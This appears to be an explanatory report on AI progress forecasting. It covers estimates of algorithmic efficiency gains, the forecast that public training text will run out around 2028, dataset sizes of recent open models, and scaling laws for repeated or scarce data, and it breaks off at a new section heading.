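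A comparison of two Alibaba models suggests that line-fitting alone does not explain the fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher. That is an efficiency gain of at least 47× a year, but it comes from only one pair of models, and the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index.

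Scher's overall estimate, taking other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher also forecast that some model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training by September 29, 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Checking the forecast fairly would require the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in it.

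### Time horizons and reasoning models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of ability, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their calculation has the same form as the one above:

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon)/(effect of compute on time horizon) − growth in compute

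The team estimated the effect of compute from different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm grows by 1.19 a year. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, its logarithm grows by 1.41. The logarithm of efficiency then grows by 1.19/0.454 − 1.41 = 1.21 a year, so efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year. The published estimate, from METR's own data, is 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. Ho's later table lists it as 3×.

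This seems to support the older rate of 3×, but it depends on the seven-month doubling time. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that METR's researchers had seen signs that the doubling time fell to four months in 2024. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives about 24× a year. Whitfill and colleagues also warn that two model families provide little evidence about the effect of compute.

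Part of the speed-up in 2024 probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this improvement in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave gains from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

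Results from Claude models suggest that about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the extra training and half from thinking for longer. Thinking for longer takes more compute each time the model is used, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on. The gain also varied by subject, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Unlike the other estimates, the 10× is a one-time gain. It adds to a yearly rate only while developers are adopting the technique, unless they keep finding improvements of similar size.

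### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher separates two quantities that forecasters often call by the same name. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has already reached that ability. Frontier progress is how fast better methods would raise the best available ability if compute grew on a given path. Catch-up progress can be measured from the compute of released models, but estimating frontier progress requires guessing what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

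Catch-up is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, often has some idea how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The leader may also have wasted compute, as with Grok 3. Sharply diminishing returns to compute at the frontier could have the opposite effect, because matching a better method there could take an enormous amount of extra compute.

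*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while the compute of frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Most of the progress at the frontier therefore came from compute. But the compute needed to reach more modest levels of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Developers also differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same ability, so an unusually efficient developer can be mistaken for a sudden advance by the whole field.

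Quoted ranges often mix frontier and catch-up rates. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts efficiency gains at 3× to 60× a year. The low end is the 2024 estimate from text prediction, and the high end is Scher's catch-up rate. The catch-up rate suits the paper's purpose, which is to assess how soon a dangerous model could be trained on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. A forecast of how far research could advance with a fixed supply of chips needs the frontier rate, for which 60× is probably much too high.

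The price of using AI is another indicator of catch-up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. Scher accepts that this suggests a lower rate than 20× to 60×, though running a model and training one are different costs. Developers can also lower the price by spending more on training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run the model by a factor of about 10.

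### Distillation and better data

Distillation can make catching up appear to take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes in Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. This is a 33-fold gain if only the smaller model's training counts, but a developer who had to train the larger model first would save no compute.

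Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how a model's own training compute relates to its ability. Scher considers this a mistake for measuring catch-up, since later developers can learn from existing models. Both choices make sense for the quantities they are meant to measure. Putting the distilled models back changed the estimate only slightly, from 6× to 5×. The difference may be small because developers often don't say which of their models are distilled, so the "undistilled" group probably includes some.

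In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training text included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also spend heavily on data. The data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI companies.

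Ho finds this persuasive partly because the alternative is hard to believe. At 10× a year, the gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million-fold, and the two networks don't look different enough to account for it.

Millidge offered little systematic evidence but proposed a test, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han's experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* came close to this, and better text saved more compute than better model recipes. But the result depends a good deal on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older web text it followed, probably because text like patents doesn't help much with the multiple-choice questions in their benchmarks.

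The conclusion that data matters most is open to several objections. Patel and Han themselves think newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible without the network becoming unstable or the chips running out of memory. An experiment with small models and fixed compute measures almost none of that benefit. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. If progress is measured by how well models predict text instead of how well they pass exams, the ablation experiments by Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the measured gain without better data.

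The distinction between data improvements and algorithmic improvements is also unclear. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts distillation and expert-written data in a separate category from algorithmic efficiency, but a commenter replied that better synthetic data is itself the product of better algorithms. For a forecast, the category matters less than whether the source of gains can continue. Filtering the same web pages more carefully must eventually stop helping, whereas developers can keep paying experts to write new problems. Progress from expert-written problems may be narrower, however. Millidge took the need for so much custom material as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

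### Ho's best guess and the missing compute

Ho's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, comes from a February 2026 review of these estimates. It is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and Ho suggested that it could easily change. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject shows no newer headline estimate up to September 2026. In October 2026 Tadepalli still used a baseline close to the older, lower pre-training rate, partly because the fall in running costs, adjusted for hardware, implied a similar rate.

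The largest gap in the data is post-training compute, which developers rarely disclose. Most databases record only pre-training, so a model that improved through long post-training appears to have improved without extra compute. Suppose an older model took 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it pre-training. A year later, another model reaches the same ability with 2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training. Total compute fell 2.5-fold, but the database shows a fivefold fall. The error would cancel if post-training made up the same share of both models' compute, but that share has been growing.

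The error may be modest for the models in these studies. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of them, though not for Grok 4. Ho and Berg put the ratio below 20% for the early reasoning models. Neither figure is based on full disclosure, and both describe models from 2025 or earlier.

Ho could find only one published rate for post-training efficiency alone, an informal figure of 3× a year that Anthropic gave without explanation. A proper estimate would require an equivalent of k for post-training, measuring how much a given amount of post-training improves ability. The Llama families can't be used to estimate this because they have no clear reasoning model, and there is too little public data on the compute used to train reasoning models elsewhere.

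## The forecast that public text will run out

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' training rule, larger training runs need more text, and the amount needed has been growing much faster than the public web. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast that language models would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 rewrite with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues moved the median date to 2028.

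Both versions use a slowly rising curve for the amount of usable text that exists and a fast-rising curve for the size of the largest training dataset. The forecast is the date when the two curves meet.

### Two stocks of text in 2022

The 2022 version counted words instead of tokens and treated ordinary text and high-quality text separately. For ordinary text, Villalobos and colleagues made five estimates and combined them.

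| Method | Estimated stock (trillion words) |
|---|---|
| All digitally recorded speech and writing | 146,000 |
| Everything that internet users have written | 2,010 |
| Popular platforms, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 |
| Pages in search engines | 221 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 96 |
| Combined estimate | 741 |

The estimate for internet users is the world's population times the share of people online times 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year, summed over the years. The combined estimate has a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words. The top of that range includes phone calls and private messages, which nobody has collected. The team thought a single rich company could probably get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion.

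High-quality text meant text that had passed some kind of filter, such as peer review, an editor or readers' votes. Villalobos and colleagues looked at what three well-known training datasets contained. About half was text scraped from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. They then estimated how much of three of these sources existed:

- digitised books: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
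- scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words
- public code: 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words

They assumed that these three would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality dataset and scaled up accordingly, which gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words. This method ties the estimate of good web text to the number of books and papers, so a small number of books would lead to a low estimate however large the web is.

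The largest datasets of 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were doubling every 16 months. The published median date for using up the high-quality stock was mid-2024 if that trend continued and early 2024 if dataset sizes grew in line with compute. Both 90% intervals ended in 2025. A simple extrapolation from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words gives late 2025, so the medians look somewhat early on the team's own figures. For ordinary text, the medians were 2032 and 2040, respectively.

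### The 2024 estimate of the stock

The 2024 version dropped the split between two kinds of text. It started from the indexed web, meaning all the pages that search engines list:

stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google doesn't publish the number of pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

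The resulting stock is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. That is an average of about 2,000 tokens, or 8 to 9 kilobytes of plain text, per page.

Two adjustments turn this raw stock into an effective one. Much of the web is spam, duplicates or fragments, so the team assumed that only 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to train on. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. With the geometric midpoint of each range,

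510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

The published figure is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The team assumed that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. Zero growth seems plausible because Google's index has fluctuated for a decade without a clear upward trend. One possible reason for this is that web pages disappear. Most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year, which could offset much of the new writing. Google may also be limiting its index to an economical size.

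The estimate leaves out text behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues used figures for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit to make four estimates of the total on closed platforms, ranging from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens. The geometric mean is 760 trillion, more than the indexed web contains. They doubted that developers would use much of this text, because of legal obstacles and because it is split among competing companies.

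### The demand for text and the crossing date

For the demand side, the 2024 version combines two projections with equal weight. The first extends the historical growth of the largest datasets, 2.4-fold a year. The second starts from projected training compute and assumes compute-optimal training. With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, and putting this into C = 6ND gives

C = 6D²/20, so D = √(20C/6)

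Here D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, D grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year, so the two projections start out close together.

The largest openly documented dataset in April 2024 was the one for Meta's Llama 3, with 15 trillion tokens. By 2028 the effective stock would be close to 400 trillion tokens, allowing for about 5% growth a year. The time to get from one to the other at 2.4-fold a year is

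ln(400/15)/ln 2.4 = 3.28/0.875 = 3.75 years

which gives January 2028. The compute-based projection agrees. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would be enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028, and the equation gives 408 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Their median for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

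The forecast date depends much less on the size of the stock of text than on how fast training datasets grow. Doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months. The 95% interval for the size of the indexed web spans a factor of 16, equivalent to only about three years of dataset growth.

| Effective stock (tokens) | Growth of datasets per year | Date of full use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion | 2.4× | early 2028 |
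| 800 trillion | 2.4× | late 2028 |
| 220 trillion | 2.4× | mid-2027 |
| 400 trillion | 3.7× | late 2026 |
| 400 trillion | 1.8× | late 2029 |

The 3.7× in the fourth row is Epoch AI's later figure for growth in language datasets, from a database that goes back to 2010.

Overtraining makes the forecast date earlier. A developer who uses 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which the 2024 version calls 5× overtraining, needs √5 (about 2.2) times as much text for the same compute. That is about one year's growth in dataset size, and the published date for this case is 2027. Overtraining by 100× requires ten times as much text, or about three years' growth, and gives a date of 2025.

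To judge how much overtraining to expect, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer who divides a fixed compute budget between training a model and running it for customers. They assumed that demand rises as the model's loss falls and drops as its price rises. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to about 100×, depending on how strongly they assumed customers respond to quality and price. They tried several values for these responses but had no measurements of them.

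### What moved the date by four years

The 2022 forecast predicted demand well. Within months of the predicted date, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's central estimate of about 11 trillion for the entire stock of high-quality text. But high-quality text did not run out, because the forecast greatly underestimated the supply.

Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The more important is a 2023 study by Penedo and others, which found that models trained only on carefully filtered web text could beat models trained on curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues therefore no longer had to limit the amount of web text they counted in proportion to books and papers, which raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Patel and Han's poor results with the Pile, one of the collections that the 2022 version had used to define quality,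 are consistent with Penedo's finding.

The other reason is evidence that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimated supply by 2 to 5. At 2.4-fold growth a year, better filtering delays the crossing by 1.8 years and repetition by 0.8 to 1.8 years. Together, the two account for most of the four-year shift.

This history is a reason for caution about the 2028 date as well. The 2022 interval for high-quality text was 4.6 to 17 trillion words, and the revised stock is several times the upper limit, even before counting repetition. The interval covered uncertainty about how many books and papers exist, but not the possibility that the definition of good text was wrong. The 10% to 40% range in the newer version is also a judgement about filters, and better filters or ways of rewriting poor text could change it again.

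### Dataset sizes since 2024

For a year, the largest disclosed datasets grew exactly as forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 a year earlier. Growth has been much slower since then. At the forecast rate of 2.4-fold a year, the largest dataset would have reached 86 trillion tokens in April 2026 and about 145 trillion by December.

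The highest stated figure for 2026 is 48 trillion tokens, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, according to MobileMasr's *Xiaomi Launches MiMo-V2.5* (2026). The model also handles other media, so some of those tokens may not be text. Xiaomi's larger *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* used only 27 trillion, according to its model card. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's Pro model. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a news item, reports 28.5 trillion for Z.ai's GLM-5, up from 23 trillion for the previous version. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion total parameters and a dataset only slightly larger than Llama 3's.

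| Model | Release | Tokens (trillion) | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 70 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 72 | 250 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | April 2026 | 48 | 15 | 3,200 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 27 | 42 | 640 |
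| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 |

Datasets grew from 15 trillion to 48 trillion in two years, an average of 1.8-fold a year, but growth slowed from 2.4-fold in the first year to 1.33-fold in the second. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, datasets would reach 400 trillion in late 2028. At 1.8-fold a year they would reach it in late 2029, and at 1.33-fold in 2033.

Epoch AI's database contains one much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. This is probably an estimate based on training compute. OpenAI did not publish the size of the dataset, and the database lists only 23 trillion tokens for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. If the larger figure were right, gpt-oss-120b would be at about three times the level of the 2.4× trend instead of below it.

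The assumption of compute-optimal training clearly does not hold for these models. All of them were trained on at least ten times the 20 tokens per active parameter that the rule prescribes, and MiMo-V2.5 was trained on 160 times as many. (The best ratio for mixtures of experts may be higher than 20, so these figures may overstate the overtraining somewhat.) The stock of public text has still lasted beyond 2025 because the heavily overtrained models used relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to train. A compute-optimal run of that size would have needed less than 6 trillion tokens, so even the nearly six times as many that it used were far below the stock.

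Token counts are also becoming a worse measure of how much human writing a model has used. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text, a quarter of the training data. The other 16 terabytes or so consist of worked mathematics, code reasoning, planning, games and rewritten documents, much of it apparently produced by other models. The forecast compares dataset sizes with the stock of human text, so it overstates how fast developers are using up that stock if the rest of the data comes from outside it.

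The choice of tokenizer affects the forecast less. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Other recent tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. A 20% difference in the token count moves the crossing date by two or three months.

### The datasets nobody outside can see

All of these figures come from developers who release their models' parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how much text their leading models train on. The 2024 forecast already lacked figures for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, so its historical trend covers only the datasets that developers chose to disclose.

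Undisclosed datasets could be much larger than disclosed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fifty times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The compute-based equation gives 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with a published dataset, had about 39 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal ratio. With Grok 4's compute, a model trained at Llama's ratio would need 58 trillion tokens, and one overtrained as heavily as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 240 trillion, or three-quarters of the effective stock. Outsiders can't tell which of these figures is closest to the truth, and all three would be lower after accounting for the compute Grok 4 used in post-training. The slowdown in disclosed datasets may therefore be a poor guide to the companies with the most compute.

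Even developers of open models usually report the size of their training data without breaking it down. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases of open models against 24 criteria for documenting pre-training. They found that 37 releases gave the size of the dataset adequately, but only three gave its breakdown by subject and two its breakdown by language. Disclosure is not improving. Between successive releases from the same developer, the score fell in 11 cases, including a drop from 6 to 3 for DeepSeek, and rose in six. Outsiders can therefore rarely work out how many of a model's training tokens were written by humans, or how many times each was used in training.

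### Publishers' restrictions on crawling

The stock estimate counts pages that search engines can find, whether or not their owners allow AI companies to use them. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the permissions of 14,000 websites that supply text to widely used training datasets. They looked at the sites' terms of service and robots.txt files, which list the crawlers that site owners want to keep out.

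In C4, a large collection of web text, about 5% of all tokens became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection. Blocking became easier in July 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began to block AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service.

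Even the largest of these numbers changes the forecast only modestly. Removing 45% of a stock of 400 trillion tokens leaves 220 trillion, which brings full use forward by about eight months, while removing 5% brings it forward by three weeks. But the sites that restrict crawlers tend to be the ones with fresh, edited text, and these probably supply more than their share of the 10% to 40% that remains after filtering. Robots.txt, however, works only if crawler operators choose to obey it, and a block does not remove the copies that developers already have. The main loss may be in new writing, which hardly affects a forecast of total tokens.

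### Web pages written by AI

The forecast is about human-written text, which makes up a shrinking share of the web. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected between 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

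| Type of site | Flagged in early 2021 | Flagged in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the 1% or so in the first column is a rough measure of how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. If that error rate has stayed the same, the later rise on .com and .org sites is far too large for such errors to explain. University and government sites show little sign of AI text.

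The share is much higher, at 35%, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. This figure may not represent all recent pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code and, as the Pew Research Center notes in its methodology, these are not a random selection. A separate study by Dolezal and others, based on the Internet Archive, also found a share of 35% for recent pages.

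If a third of new pages are not human-written, the stock of human text grows more slowly than the web. If the web grows by 5% a year and human text by 3.3%, the crossing comes about a month earlier, because the stock grows little before 2028 at either rate. AI-written pages matter more because they add to the work of filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* describes removing mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on the output of other models. The detector would also flag pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI, which may still be good training text.

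### Spending on post-training

The compute-based projection assumes that all training compute goes into learning from a dataset of existing text. But in post-training, a model learns largely from text that models produce. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using expert examples and then reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They then trained a single model to match the specialists on answers that the single model generated. Apart from the initial examples and the task descriptions, this training uses hardly any of the stock of public text.

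Post-training therefore weakens the link between total compute and the text needed, but a one-off shift has only a small effect. If post-training rose from almost none to half of all training compute, the text needed for the rest would fall by a factor of √2. With total compute growing fivefold a year, that would delay the crossing by about five months. For total compute to keep growing without requiring more text, post-training's share would have to keep rising. If developers held pre-training compute constant and put all further growth into post-training, the equation would give no crossing date.

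There is too little evidence to say how far this has gone. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the post-training in detail but does not give its share of the compute. Scher estimated that post-training used less than a tenth of the compute for most models up to 2025, with Grok 4 as an exception. Total compute has grown as the forecast assumed. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the rate Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028.

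### Full use of the stock and the pace of progress

Neither version of the forecast predicts that AI progress will stop, though people often cite it that way. "Full use" means that one model's training dataset is as large as the effective stock. The 2022 summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), called its assumptions of constant trends and no major gains in data efficiency "unrealistic". It put the chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. This estimate came from a poll of the organisation's staff, not from the model.

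In the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues similarly wrote that new methods would be necessary to sustain progress beyond 2030. They expected such methods to succeed because a shortage would give companies a strong reason to pay for them, and they named synthetic data, other media and more efficient learning as candidates. This expectation is a judgement about incentives that the equations neither support nor contradict.

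If no new method arrives, a developer could hold the text at 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model, which the team calls undertraining. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted scaling law, a compute-optimal model on that much text would have 15 trillion parameters, with a size penalty of about 0.012 and a text penalty of about 0.009. Enlarging the model reduces only the size penalty, so the reducible loss could fall from 0.021 to no lower than 0.009. With unlimited text, reaching 0.009 would take about a hundred times more compute than training the 15-trillion-parameter model.

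This matches the team's own result that undertraining can provide as much benefit as up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that getting most of this benefit would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and that undertraining could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years before a plateau.

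## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

Besides enlarging the model, a developer who has used all the available text can train on the same text repeatedly, use a different training method that extracts more from each pass, or have another model rewrite the text in new forms. The 2028 forecast allowed only for repetition, which it counted as multiplying the stock by at most five.

### The value of repeated text

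In a 2023 study, Muennighoff and others trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying the number of passes through the data. With compute held fixed, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as using only fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra compute no longer reduced the loss.

To describe this, they replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number, D′. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the formula in a form equivalent to

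D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion usable tokens and trains on them four times, so that R = 3. Then D′ = 100 + 1,500 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or 372 trillion. Training on 400 trillion tokens, counting repeats, therefore has the same benefit as training once on 372 trillion unique tokens.

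| Passes | Tokens processed (trillion) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillion) | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 197 | 97% |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 85% |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 65% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 38% |
| 42 | 4,200 | 1,502 | 7% |
| No limit | – | 1,600 | 0% |

Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of between 3× and 15× from the 2023 study. They cut the top of that range to 5× because reaching 15× would take a very inefficient training run, unlike anything developers normally do. By the formula, a gain of 5× takes about six passes and a gain of 15× takes about 42, and every pass uses the same amount of compute. Using 15× instead of 5× would have moved the crossing date by only a little over a year.

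### When repetition does harm

The formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and its loss fell with extra passes and then rose. They note that, before fitting its formula, the 2023 study removed most of the runs that overfitted.

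Lovelace and colleagues kept the ordinary scaling law and added a penalty for repetition. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count in full in the text term, but each repeat also adds to the penalty, which is larger for big models and small datasets. This version fitted the 2023 study's own published runs better than the 2023 formula did, with the overfitted runs put back in.

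Choosing a good training plan is a more demanding test of the law. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the predicted best plan under the 2023 formula was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven passes. Under a fuller version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the second reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the first.

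Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after roughly

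passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. This comes to around five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes, so it seems much too generous. Among the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse than the single pass.

These results support the forecast's modest allowance. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, five passes make a dataset worth three times its size and ten passes make it worth 5.5 times. However, the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. On a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion, which suggests that a developer who has run out of text can usefully repeat it fewer times as models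 grow. The best number barely changed when the unique text grew along with the model.

The order of the repeats also matters. Models that finished all the passes over one part of the data before starting the next had a much higher loss than models whose repeats were spread out, even though both trained on the same tokens the same number of times.

### Training with plentiful compute and scarce text

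Researchers usually use scaling laws to decide how to allocate a limited compute budget. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues instead examined how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited.

Their first change was to regularization, which means any method that discourages memorising. Weight decay does this by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and passes all tuned, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting, and the loss followed

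L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The best loss they could get without the stronger weight decay was 3.75.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any one model. Two models of 300 million parameters can therefore beat one of 600 million. If both the number of models and their size could grow without limit, the estimated loss would fall to 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

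The 5.17× figure depends on extrapolating to infinity twice. An ensemble that was actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much text. The baseline already repeats its data, so both gains come on top of the gain from repetition. Running eight models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small model trained partly on an ensemble's output kept 83% of the improvement.

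Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains at each size. Their fitted curves imply that the gain would persist with more data, but the usable web is more than 60,000 times larger than their largest dataset. Some evidence closer to current practice comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already trained. Eight copies were trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and then averaged, and they scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings scored 39.2%.

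Slowrun, an open competition, takes the same approach, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of the data shortage. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and essentially unlimited compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), who include the competition's organisers, report a method that saves many versions of a model during a single run. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and each cycle pushes the model into a new configuration. Each version also learns from the predictions of the one before it, and the final system is a weighted average of all the versions.

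| Method | Total passes | Text efficiency relative to a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | about 10× |
| q0 | 256 | about 12× |
| q0, longer run | 960 | about 12.9× |

These factors use a different baseline from Kim and colleagues', so 12.9× and 5.17× aren't comparable. Making up for scarce text also takes a lot of compute. With 1.8 billion parameters, 960 passes over 100 million tokens take at least 10^21 FLOP. A compute-optimal run using that many FLOP would need about 59 billion fresh tokens, nearly 600 times as many as the contestants had. Almost quadrupling the number of passes, from 256 to 960, raised the efficiency by less than a tenth.

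### The contest between diffusion and ordinary models

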